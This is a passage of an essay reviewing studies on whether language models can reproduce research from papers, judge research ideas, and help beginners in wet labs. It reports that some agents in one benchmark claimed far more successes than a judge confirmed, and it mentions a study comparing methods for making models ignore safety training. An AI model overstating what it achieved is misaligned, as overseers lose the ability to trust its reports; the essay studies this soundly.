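These figures are not comparable with the 41.4 per cent for people, who took the full test. With the same set-up, o1 scored 43.4 per cent on Code-Dev but only 24.4 per cent on the full version, and its scores on the two were weakly correlated. Qwen also tested its own model and used a different judge from OpenAI's. Even so, the improvement since o1 is very large.

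A score of 93 per cent is surprising if the papers fully specify only 37 per cent of the coding requirements. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the score is weighted and Liu and colleagues used a slightly larger set of papers. But the models must be getting a lot of information from other sources. The authors' notes supply some of it. Models may also fill gaps with standard practice, which they have learned from thousands of other papers and programs. They may also have memorised the authors' own code, or the judge may be lenient, and either would make the score less impressive.

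Tests that require a matching result give much lower scores. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, took 100 papers from a 2025 conference and picked one numerical result from each for agents to reproduce. They sorted the papers by what the authors had released:

| What the authors released | Papers | Results reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
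| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| No code, but the data are public | 33 | 15% |

The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so these figures are probably well below what the strongest models could do. Each row also covers different papers, and those without code may be harder to reproduce for other reasons. But the best agent failed on most papers even when it had everything it needed, so gaps in the text can't be the only problem.

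Stronger models do well when given code that is known to work. On *CORE-Bench Hard*, a Princeton leaderboard for rerunning such code, Claude Opus 4.5 got 78 per cent of the tasks right, rising to 95.5 per cent after people checked the marking.

A much larger and looser trial took place in the summer of 2026, when 1,221 people used coding agents to check papers from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that they examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. They verified at least one claim in 51 per cent of the papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12 per cent. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

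### Antennas, molecules and robots

Machine learning is a favourable field for these tests because models have read so much code of the kind they need to write. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) contains 93 tasks from other fields, including antennas, optical devices, computational chemistry, materials science and robotics, and agents had to use each field's own simulation software. An expert completed each task within the same computing limits before it was included, so all of the tasks were possible.

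The best agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, earned 59 per cent of the available credit on average. But it earned more than 90 per cent, which the researchers counted as a full reproduction, on only 13 of the 93 tasks. On 71 tasks, none of the ten agents achieved a full reproduction. The Astra agent scored 73 per cent for setting up the model of the experiment and 69 per cent for running it, but 53 per cent for showing that the output supported the paper's claim. On a task that involved coupling light into a chip, it got full marks for running the simulation but only 42 per cent for the evidence it produced.

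A simulation can run without errors and give plausible numbers while representing the wrong physical object, so an error message is more helpful than a plausible wrong answer. Average scores ranged from 34 per cent for radio-frequency filters to 84 per cent for materials science. All the tasks were simulations, so even this broader test did not measure how well models can do wet-lab work.

### Tacit knowledge as a set of choices

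Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, tried to work out where an agent can find what a paper omits. They treat a program as the outcome of many choices, such as how to scale the data or when to stop training. They then define four sets of resources, each containing everything in the one before:

- R₀ is the paper itself.
- R₁ adds the papers it cites, with their code.
- R₂ adds feedback from running the new program, including error messages, training logs and results.
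- R₃ adds the code of a wider group of papers that share the same practices, and feedback from running that code too.

If R ⊢ φ means that a particular agent can settle choice φ correctly using resources R, the tacit knowledge in a paper is:

K = {φ : R₀ ⊬ φ and R₃ ⊢ φ}

It consists of the choices that the agent cannot settle from the paper but can settle with all the resources. Li and colleagues divide these choices using Collins's three labels. A choice is relational if the agent can settle it with the cited papers' code, somatic if the agent also needs feedback, and collective if the agent needs the wider group.

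PaperRepro follows the same steps using Claude Opus 4.5. It picks out the cited papers whose code is most relevant and chooses which pieces to reuse, adapt or write from scratch. It then repeatedly runs and repairs the resulting program. Finally, it uses a list of common practices that it compiled earlier by reproducing a separate set of 191 papers and looking for patterns.

The researchers tested it on 40 papers about recommendation systems, time series and graph learning (which deals with data about networks). They ran both the official program and the rebuilt one and calculated:

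gap = |official result − rebuilt result| / the larger of the two

A program that doesn't run has a gap of 100 per cent, and one that does better than the original also has a gap. PaperRepro's average was 10.04 per cent, compared with 34.7 per cent for the best rival system using the same model. It ranged from about 3 per cent for long-term forecasting to 25 per cent for detecting anomalies. The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time:

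| Part removed | Average gap, recommendation systems | Average gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Analysis of what to reuse from cited papers' code | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| List of common practices | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Selection of the most relevant cited papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Feedback from running the program | 49.6% | 52.3% |

Losing feedback hurt results the most, but the four increases can't be read as shares of the knowledge missing from a paper, because the parts overlap. For recommendation systems, the increases add up to more than 100 percentage points. An average gap of 50 per cent could mean that every program was half wrong, or that half of them matched perfectly and the rest crashed.

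PaperRepro also had unusually informative feedback, because it compared its results with the paper's and could keep making repairs until the difference was small enough. An agent working this way might reach the right number with the wrong method. Experts who read the code gave it an average of 8.5 out of 10 for faithfulness and completeness, compared with 6.2 for the best rival, so this probably did not happen very often.

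### Do Collins's labels fit?

The label "relational" fits well because authors leave out steps they expect readers to know from earlier work, and readers can find those steps in the earlier code.

The somatic label doesn't fit, because nothing in a program is bodily. Li and colleagues' examples include the dimensions of a table of numbers and the training schedule. Once the agent finds the right setting, anyone can copy it as a line of code, unlike Checkhov's feel for how much grease to put on a thread. The original authors already had that line in their files, so in Collins's terms it was relational knowledge that they had not passed on. The skill of looking at a training log and guessing what has gone wrong is closer to what Collins meant by somatic knowledge. But the agent already has that skill, and Li and colleagues' definition counts only the choices the agent makes.

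PaperRepro's list of practices consists of written rules that recur across a group of similar papers and improve results. Other models also did better when the researchers gave them the list. The rules are explicit by design, so they aren't collective knowledge in Collins's sense. They are conventions that people could state but usually don't, so they too are closer to relational knowledge. Still, the result means a machine can recover some of a community's habits from the programs its members publish. The list doesn't cover the habits that matter most in Collins's work on physicists, such as whom to take seriously.

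The definition has some odd consequences. How a choice is classified depends on the agent, so a choice that is tacit for a weak model may be obvious to a stronger one with the same paper. The order of the steps also matters. If either the cited code or a test run would settle a choice, it counts as relational only because the code comes first. A choice that no agent can recover with any of the resources does not count as tacit, although it may be the most serious omission in the paper.

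### Leakage

All of these scores would be too high if the models had seen the answers in training, a problem known as leakage or contamination. The code for almost every PaperBench paper is online. Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent for contamination to have affected the models they tested, but warned that it might affect later ones. The models in Qwen's table came out in 2026, about two years after the papers.

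The simplest precaution against leakage is to test on new papers. Li and colleagues used only papers dated 2025 or later, but Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and may have been trained on the code for some of them. Leakage is unlikely to explain their main result, because the rival systems used the same model and did much worse, as did PaperRepro without feedback.

Tests built from new material can still include answers that were in a model's training data. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested 580 code repositories created in late 2023, around or after the reported end of three models' training data. Its tool flagged between 68 and 82 repositories per model as likely to have been in the training data, compared with about 29 expected by chance. One reason is that programmers copy older code into new projects.

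It is harder to say how much leakage raises scores. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) reports that code-writing scores rose by about 6 to 22 per cent when a model had seen a task description together with its solution. Seeing the two separately had no such effect. An increase of that size would not raise a PaperBench score from 43 to 93 per cent, but the newest models are far larger than those tested and may remember more.

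Older, famous papers are poor tests of how much a model can learn from a paper. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) reports that all 12 runs on four papers passed the system's own checks for completion. But those papers, from 2016 to 2023, introduced popular methods that other programmers have since implemented many times, so the agents may not have needed to learn much from the papers. The papers without code in *RECLAIM* are better tests because there was no official program to memorise. Testing the strongest models on papers like these would be more informative than another high score on PaperBench.

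### Models marking models

PaperBench's judge agreed with human markers on about 83 per cent of requirements. Over hundreds of requirements, its errors partly cancel out unless it is consistently too strict or too generous. On CORE-Bench Hard, automatic marking scored Claude Opus 4.5 nearly 18 percentage points too low. With errors this large, the differences of a few points at the top of Qwen's table mean little. In *PaperBenchX*, GPT-5.6 Sol marked every agent's work, including its own, although automatic checks covered whatever a program could test directly.

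Agents' reports on their own work are even less reliable. In *RECLAIM*, agents reported 128 successes, but the judge, which examined the logs and output files, confirmed 73. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, reported 43 successes, of which the judge confirmed ten. The strongest agent underreported its successes, counting 19 when the judge found 27.

### Reading with and without feedback

None of these tests completely isolates the effect of learning from text. All the models had been through reinforcement learning, and even in PaperBench Code-Dev an agent can run parts of its program while writing it. PaperRepro comes closest to a direct comparison. Without feedback, its average gap was about five times as large as that of the full system. But the version without feedback still benefited from earlier feedback, because its list of common practices came partly from running other papers' programs.

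Reading still contributed a great deal. Choosing the wrong papers to learn from did nearly as much harm as losing feedback, and more than 70 per cent of the code in PaperRepro's first drafts was copied or adapted from earlier programs. When a method mostly recombines published parts, a model that has read widely can do much of the work before it runs anything.

Feedback also helps only if the agent uses it. The most common mistake in *RECLAIM*, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. On average, failed attempts used only 29 per cent of the available computing time. The agents that succeeded usually checked a component against a published figure before starting the expensive part of the experiment. A whole run cost about $12, a tiny fraction of the cost of an experiment in the cancer project. The agents that failed lacked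 the habit of looking for their own mistakes, which a longer paper would not have given them.

The models also had a published number to check against. A researcher trying a new idea has no such number, and has to decide whether a disappointing result means the program is faulty or the idea is bad.

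## Tests of language models judging untested research ideas

Choosing which ideas to test, and when to give up on one, takes research taste. People often call this the most tacit part of research, because experienced scientists can make these choices without being able to say how. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, treat it as a clear case of what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. They cite an analysis of 48 studies in which journal reviewers' agreement averaged 0.17, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

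A tester can measure how well a language model judges research ideas even if nobody can explain how it does so. The tester describes an idea to the model, withholds the outcome, asks the model to predict it and counts how often the prediction is right. The harder parts are hiding the outcome properly and deciding which outcome matters. An idea can work in an experiment, get into a good journal, attract citations or impress a colleague, and an idea that does one of these doesn't always do the others.

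### Predicting neuroscience results

An early test of this kind, BrainBench, used 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, wrote a second version of each abstract with a different result, and the test was to pick the real one. For each version they calculated the model's perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is:

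perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

The version that was less surprising to the model counted as its choice. Fifteen models averaged 81.4 per cent, compared with 63.4 per cent for 171 neuroscientists, most of them doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or academic staff. Even the people who rated themselves most expert on an item scored only 66.2 per cent.

The abstracts dated from 2023, so some could have been in the models' training data. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised them, using a check that did flag the Gettysburg Address as memorised. The models also did no better on abstracts from early in the year, which had had more time to enter the training data.

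A bigger problem is that scientists write abstracts after they know the result. They choose which background and methods to mention so that the finding makes sense, and a good reader may pick up hints from those choices. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences. This fits Luo and colleagues' view that the models were using the methods to predict the result, but the models could also have been using the hints. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text running backwards also did very well on BrainBench, so the test evidently doesn't require reading an abstract the way a scientist would. The models' success on BrainBench shows that the literature contains patterns that help to predict results, but it is weaker evidence that models can judge ideas nobody has tried.

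### Picking the better of two AI methods

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, removed all results from the descriptions. They took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asked a model which had done better on most of the paper's tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a search tool for finding related papers. It chose correctly on 77 per cent of 1,585 new pairs.

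To prevent leakage, the researchers used test pairs in which at least one method was published after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and limited the search tool to papers from before that date. They also tested whether the system relied on shortcuts. For example, adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea did not fool it. Across 289 possible shortcuts, its accuracy averaged 81 per cent where the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 69 per cent where it pointed to the wrong one, so shortcuts explain at most part of the score.

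Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent, and stronger models of the time did little better. Each pair of ideas was presented in both orders, and a model had to pick the right idea both times, so one that guessed afresh each time would score only 25 per cent. These models may have had some ability to judge the ideas but applied it inconsistently.

The comparison with people is much smaller, covering only 45 pairs. Five researchers in language processing, from a group of 25, judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, and the system was right on 29. With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50 to 78 per cent. Nine minutes is also much less than a researcher would spend before committing months to a project.

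The most relevant test used ideas that had never been published. In an earlier study, experts had carried out 35 ideas, about half from a model and half from people, with each expert spending an average of 103 hours. Wen and colleagues had the system predict whether each idea would outperform the standard method it was meant to beat. Leaving out ties, the system was right on 21 of 33. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

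A larger study got a similar score with a much smaller model. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards of AI methods. Their trained model scored 77.1 per cent, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5. But they did not split the main training and test sets by date, so the model could learn from papers published later than the ones it was judging, which is easier than forecasting.

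Even a fallible judge could save a lot of work. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas would succeed, and a judge correctly classifies 77 per cent of both the good and the bad ones. It would pass about 8 good ideas and 21 bad ones. If only those were tested, more than a quarter of the experiments would succeed, instead of a tenth. At 60 per cent accuracy, only one in seven would succeed. This is why taste matters in forecasts of automated AI research, where computing for experiments is limited.

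### Learning from journals' decisions

In many fields nobody can run a quick experiment to settle which idea was better, so Gong and colleagues used journals' decisions instead. They first released the work in March 2026, using management papers, and later extended it to eight social sciences. A model rewrote each published article as a short pitch containing its research question and theory, without the methods, the results or the names of the authors and journal. The test was to identify from the pitch which of four journal tiers had published the article.

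They trained several models on 4,479 management pitches labelled with the right tier, and tested them on 120 others from articles published after June 2025. They also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and 174 junior researchers. For some of the models they ran a second test, which was to pick the better of two pitches:

| | Right tier out of four | Better of two pitches |
|---|---|---|
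| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% | — |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% | — |
| Leading general models, early 2026 | 31.1% on average | 74.0% to 78.7% |
| GPT-4.1 before training | About 25% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4.1 after training | 55.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small model, after training | 59.2% | — |

The general models were nearly useless at naming a pitch's tier but good at saying which of two pitches had appeared in the better journal. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 per cent of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the 11 general models never used the bottom tier. They had apparently learned a good deal about which ideas journals prefer, but not where the boundaries between tiers lie. The extra training mostly taught them those boundaries, and improved GPT-4.1's ranking of pairs by only eight percentage points.

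The editors had a similar handicap, because nobody had shown them thousands of labelled examples. Each pitch had only about three expert ratings, and the majority vote leaves out the 31 pitches on which the experts tied. The editors' task was also harder than usual, because they can normally read a paper's methods and results before deciding on it. So the test shows that a model can learn a journal system's habits from its record, but not that the model would make a better editor. The result still counts against the view that collective knowledge can't be learned from text.

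Gong and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for reasoning to the right tier. It reached 40.3 per cent, well below the models trained on labelled examples. They suggest that putting this kind of judgment into words makes it worse, as Polanyi might have expected, though a different way of training the model to reason might have done better.

### Learning from citations

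Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead of journals. They drew about 720,000 pairs of papers from 2.1 million preprints. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had far more citations. A model read the titles and abstracts of both papers, reasoned about them, and received a reward if it picked the more cited one.

The best trained model was right on 82.7 per cent of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7 per cent before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 81.6 per cent with no special training. The trained model did just as well on papers from 2025, which were newer than its training examples. Training also helped when both papers were by the same academic, so the model had learned more than which authors are famous. The researchers did not test people on the same pairs.

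*TastyBench*, a small test from December 2025, had found almost no such ability. Its makers ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by citation velocity, the rate at which citations accumulate:

V(t) = dC/dt

where C is the number of citations at time t. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 read a summary of each idea without its results, and all three were about equally bad at predicting the ranking.

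Newer models may explain some of the difference, but the tasks also differed. The 38 papers were all on one narrow subject and all had at least 20 citations, so they were harder to tell apart than the pairs Tong and colleagues used, which they chose for a large gap in citations. Their models also read the abstracts, which normally include the results. When Gemini read the full introduction and methods of the *TastyBench* papers, which often discuss the results too, its ranking correlated with the real one at 0.525. Much of the apparent taste in citation tests may therefore come from seeing how an idea turned out, which a researcher choosing what to try next can't see.

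### What journals and citations reward

Both measures also favour fashionable topics. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the model correctly prefers a paper on training algorithms to one on producing training data, after considering how lasting each topic is and its "citation momentum". These considerations are useful to someone who wants citations. The same model predicted which papers would get more attention online with 86.3 per cent accuracy, higher than its score for citations. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned something general about scientific value, but it may instead have learned what generally makes papers popular.

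Journals can make the same kind of mistake for years. The papers in the cancer replication project came mostly from leading journals, yet the typical effect was much weaker when the experiments were repeated. A model trained to predict what those journals accept would have learned to recommend much of that work. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit a preference for small advances and established theories. Every pitch in their test had been published somewhere, so they did not test whether a model could recognise a good idea that every journal had rejected.

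Studies that use experimental results, such as Wen and colleagues', have a clearer standard for judging ideas, because they can check which method performed better. But a method can do well on current tests without leading to further progress, and a failed idea may still help other researchers decide what to try next.

### Judging ideas and having them

In principle, a model that recognises good ideas could be used to pick the best from hundreds of generated ones. Tong and colleagues instead tried to train a second model to generate good ideas directly. It proposed follow-ups to recent papers and was rewarded according to how often the citation-trained judge preferred each proposal to the model's other attempts. After training, its ideas beat those it produced before training 81.5 per cent of the time.

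Three other language models judged that contest, and nobody carried out any of the ideas. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the new ideas still won 73 per cent of the time. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the citation data, and the model may partly have learned to write proposals that language models rate highly. Mule and colleagues note that ideas from models often fail to bring real improvements when tested.

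### Models and a company's own researchers

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, reports a test built at Anthropic in 2026 to compare models' judgments of research proposals with those of researchers. Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, a model has to say which one a researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5 was right on 60 per cent of pairs when it reasoned for as long as it could, and on 48 per cent when it reasoned briefly. No other model did clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would be right on 77 per cent.

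That last figure depends on careful selection. At first, researchers agreed on only 53 per cent of comparisons. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after they discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments people felt strongly about. It rose further when Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. Researchers most often disagreed because they made different predictions, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations. In 17 per cent of cases, one of them had misread the proposal.

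Nobody ran the proposed experiments in this test either, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would score lower wherever it disagreed with them. Still, the result usefully qualifies the high scores on predicting citations, because it shows that models are much worse at predicting what specialists think of detailed plans in a narrow field. This may be because less public text shows how specialists judge such plans.

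Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test using 129 moments from real work sessions in early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had gone down a wrong path. Anthropic staff showed various models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the model's suggestion better 51 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

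The test includes only moments when a person chose badly, so, as Anthropic acknowledges, these figures don't show that the newer model has better judgment than the staff. A model could do better than the staff at most of these moments and still do worse over a whole project. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative because the test used the same moments for every model, although a judge from the same model family may favour the newer model's writing style.

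Models can also partly make up for poor judgment of ideas by trying more of them. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an AI safety problem with a clear numerical score and let them choose their own experiments. Two staff members had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to the company's full-sized models.

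*TastyBench* distinguishes strategic taste (choosing a problem) from tactical taste (choosing how to attack it). Nearly all the tests so far concern tactical taste. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company were still making the strategic choices in September 2026, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what its agents wrote. That small share may partly reflect what staff chose to delegate, so it doesn't measure what the agents could do.

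### Hiding the future from a model

A stricter test of what reading can achieve is to give a model only text from before a certain date, then see whether it can anticipate what came later. Gong and colleagues did part of this by training one model on journal decisions from 2015 to 2020 and testing it on management articles from after June 2025. It chose the right tier 46.7 per cent of the time, compared with 58.3 per cent for the same model trained on recent decisions. It rated about 50 per cent more articles as exceptional than it should have, because the standard for the top journals had risen.

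So some of what the model learned lasted at least five years, and some went out of date. The essay *Research is exploration* predicts this pattern. It argues that people acquire taste from experience of experiments, which can be second-hand, as in a textbook, and that taste loses value as a field moves into new territory. To stay current, a model that only reads would need a steady supply of new papers by people who had done the experiments.

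However, the 2015–2020 model's pretraining included much later text, and only its last stage of training used old records. Training and test data are more cleanly separated for the models of Wen and of Tong and their colleagues, since some of their test papers appeared after the underlying model was finished. But those models only had to choose between ideas that other people had already thought of.

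To test whether a model could have made a past discovery, researchers would have to pretrain it from scratch on text that predates the discovery. Less of that text exists, so the model would be weaker in every way and a failure would be hard to interpret. If even a few documents had the wrong date, they could leak the answer, which would make a success suspicious. New discoveries, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, avoid the risk of leaks because there is no later text.

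## Laboratory trials of beginners helped by language models

Rebuilding a program or ranking research ideas takes place entirely on a computer. In a wet lab, unless a language model directs a robot, it can only advise the person doing the experiment by hand. Its usefulness then depends on how much a beginner can do with its advice.

By early 2025, language models seemed to give very good advice. OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. In summer 2025, Righetti and Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a trial to find out whether beginners could use such answers to do laboratory work successfully.

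### Eight weeks without a teacher

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people recruited around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Although they were beginners in the laboratory, most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects. A statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

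Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. Using low-risk materials, they attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. The staff told them what to produce but not how, so they had to find a method and choose what they needed from a list that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group had produced each result.

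The staff gave safety training but no technical help, and participants could read online forums but not post questions. Unlike Collins's laser builders, who could telephone someone who had already built a laser, the participants had only published material, their own attempts and, in one group, a model. The trial therefore comes unusually close to testing how far someone can get in a laboratory without a teacher.

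Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task. The researchers' main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks.

| Task | Internet alone | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
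| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people finished the core tasks with the internet alone, and four finished them with models. Chance could easily produce that difference.

### More progress without more finishers

The result surprised people who had expected a large benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent would finish with the internet alone and 40 per cent with models. In a companion survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12 per cent with the internet alone and 27 per cent with models. After they had seen the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk varied notably less.

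So few people finished that the trial could not measure the effect precisely. Two more finishers in the model group would have put that group ahead. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. If models raised the completion rate from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent, a trial would need roughly 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

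The researchers therefore added an analysis that combined all five tasks, allowing for differences in the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the participants. It estimated:

success rate with models / success rate with the internet alone = 1.42

For a typical task of the same kind, the analysis gives a 95 per cent probability that the ratio of success with a model to success without one is between 0.74 and 2.62, and about an 86 per cent probability that it is above 1. Models may have more than doubled success or reduced it by a quarter, though a modest improvement is more likely than either. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

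The forecasters had expected completion of the core tasks to be about 2.25 times as high with models. The estimated range for this ratio was 0.69 to 2.35, so the trial did not clearly rule out their forecast. They were more clearly wrong about how hard the tasks would be.

Models did seem to help people get further. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group completed every step except the last one in assembling DNA. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because someone who is ahead at one step is likely to be ahead at the next. A statistical analysis that accounted for how far each person got estimated the probability that models helped at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

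Better progress is compatible with no increase in finishers. Someone who finds a suitable method on the second day instead of the tenth has made progress, but may still get stuck at the final step. Completing the core sequence also requires three successes by the same person. If the tasks were independent, the chance of this would be:

P(all three) = P(cells) × P(DNA) × P(virus)

Suppose models raised each of these three chances by a fifth. The chance of finishing would rise by about 73 per cent, because 1.2³ is about 1.73. A group of 76 would then have about nine finishers instead of five, a difference that luck could hide. The tasks in the trial were not independent, since the same people tended to do well at several and some tasks required success at an earlier one, but the number of finishers would be small in any case.

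### The skill that beginners could learn

Models seemed to help most with growing cells. In the model group, 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80 and 63 per cent, and the difference met that standard. The model group also succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. With several tasks and two ways of counting participants, one result might look good by luck, but the model group did better on all of these measures.

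The success of the group without models is just as important for the theory of tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it requires clean technique and the ability to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, which scientists traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the beginners managed it within eight weeks, without a mentor or a model. In Polanyi's terms, many of them bridged the gap that instructions leave. They could keep trying, and they could tell from dead cells when they had failed.

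Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The comparison slightly understates the models' value, because the survey rated each model separately and participants could divide their preferences among several. But a video can show what healthy cells look like and demonstrate movements that are hard to describe. A beginner can copy some of this without anyone putting it into words. Checkhov's visit to Glasgow had the same advantage, although someone learning from a video has nobody to watch them and correct their mistakes.

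People in the model group sent an average of 23 messages a day, and 60 per cent uploaded at least one image. The heaviest users did no better at growing cells than the lightest. People may have turned to the model more when they were in trouble, so this doesn't prove that using it more is useless. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group became less convinced that models were helping, while the other group became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so the change probably reflects disappointment with the models and not just with the work.

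Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners could not recognise bad answers and did not know what to ask next. A test question about a failed experiment includes an accurate description of the failure, which a beginner in the laboratory has to supply. All participants had four hours of training in using models before the trial, which may not have been enough.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that supplied the models, partly funded the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers registered the main measure in advance and registered the analysis plan before learning who was in which group, which limits how much anyone could have shaped the main result.

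### Wrong advice

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) urges readers of AI safety tests to ask what a test measured and which claims the measurement supports. Batalis compares this to reading a biology paper that claims a treatment stops cells from making a protein, when the researchers have shown only that treated cells contain less of it. The cells might instead be breaking the protein down faster. The Active Site trial measured how many people succeeded. The low numbers don't prove that beginners lacked practical skill, as some readers concluded, because a skilled person following bad instructions would also have failed.

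To find out which had happened, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. The team came from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They looked closely at assembling DNA, the one task in which the model group did worse. Participants had to choose the right components and a suitable method before starting the practical work. They could do this on a computer, and a good model should have been most useful for this sort of problem.

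The original analysis recorded 60 people in the model group as requesting materials, and 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which seemed to leave 44 people whose hands had let them down. But many of the 56 had asked for several options, of which only some were right, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones:

| Stage | People in the model group |
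|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right components in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

So 31 of the 60 were following a plan that could not have worked. Hong and colleagues also found in the conversations that models often recommended the wrong components. The model group made its first requests sooner than the internet group but asked for the right materials about as often. A beginner who quickly gets a wrong answer has no reason to keep looking, so a fast wrong answer can do more harm than a slow search.

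The knowledge missing from these 31 attempts was explicit, meaning that it can be written down. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the limits of what people can learn from text, and much stronger evidence about mid-2025 models and the questions beginners asked them.

Practical difficulties still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan did not succeed. The success rate of 41 per cent (12 of 29) is not a reliable estimate of what the whole group could have done with good advice. People who chose correctly may have been more careful or more capable in other ways, and those who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore describe 41 per cent as an upper limit. The count also uses each person's last attempt, and someone who found the right plan in the final week had little time left to make it work.

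With better advice, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group (32 per cent) might have completed the task, compared with 18 per cent of the group that had only the internet. This estimate optimistically assumes that all 60 people would have used a workable plan and that 41 per cent of them would have succeeded. The benefit would have been substantial, but most of the model group would still have failed.

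Rodriguez and colleagues also tested models from 2026, which no longer made several of the serious mistakes and handled poorly written questions much better, which is important for beginners. They expect a new trial to find more uplift, and their evidence makes that likely. But answering an old question correctly is only part of helping someone through eight weeks of work. A participant who got a better first answer would have moved on to other problems, and nobody knows how well the newer models would have handled those.

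The trial and its reanalysis have since become evidence in a policy dispute. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on inexperience as protection from misuse.

### A pilot with ten people

Few other trials have put beginners in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier ones as short or limited to about ten people. One was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in December 2025, in which ten employees with no wet-lab experience attempted a standard molecular biology task lasting several days. Some had an AI reasoning model, and the others had only the internet.

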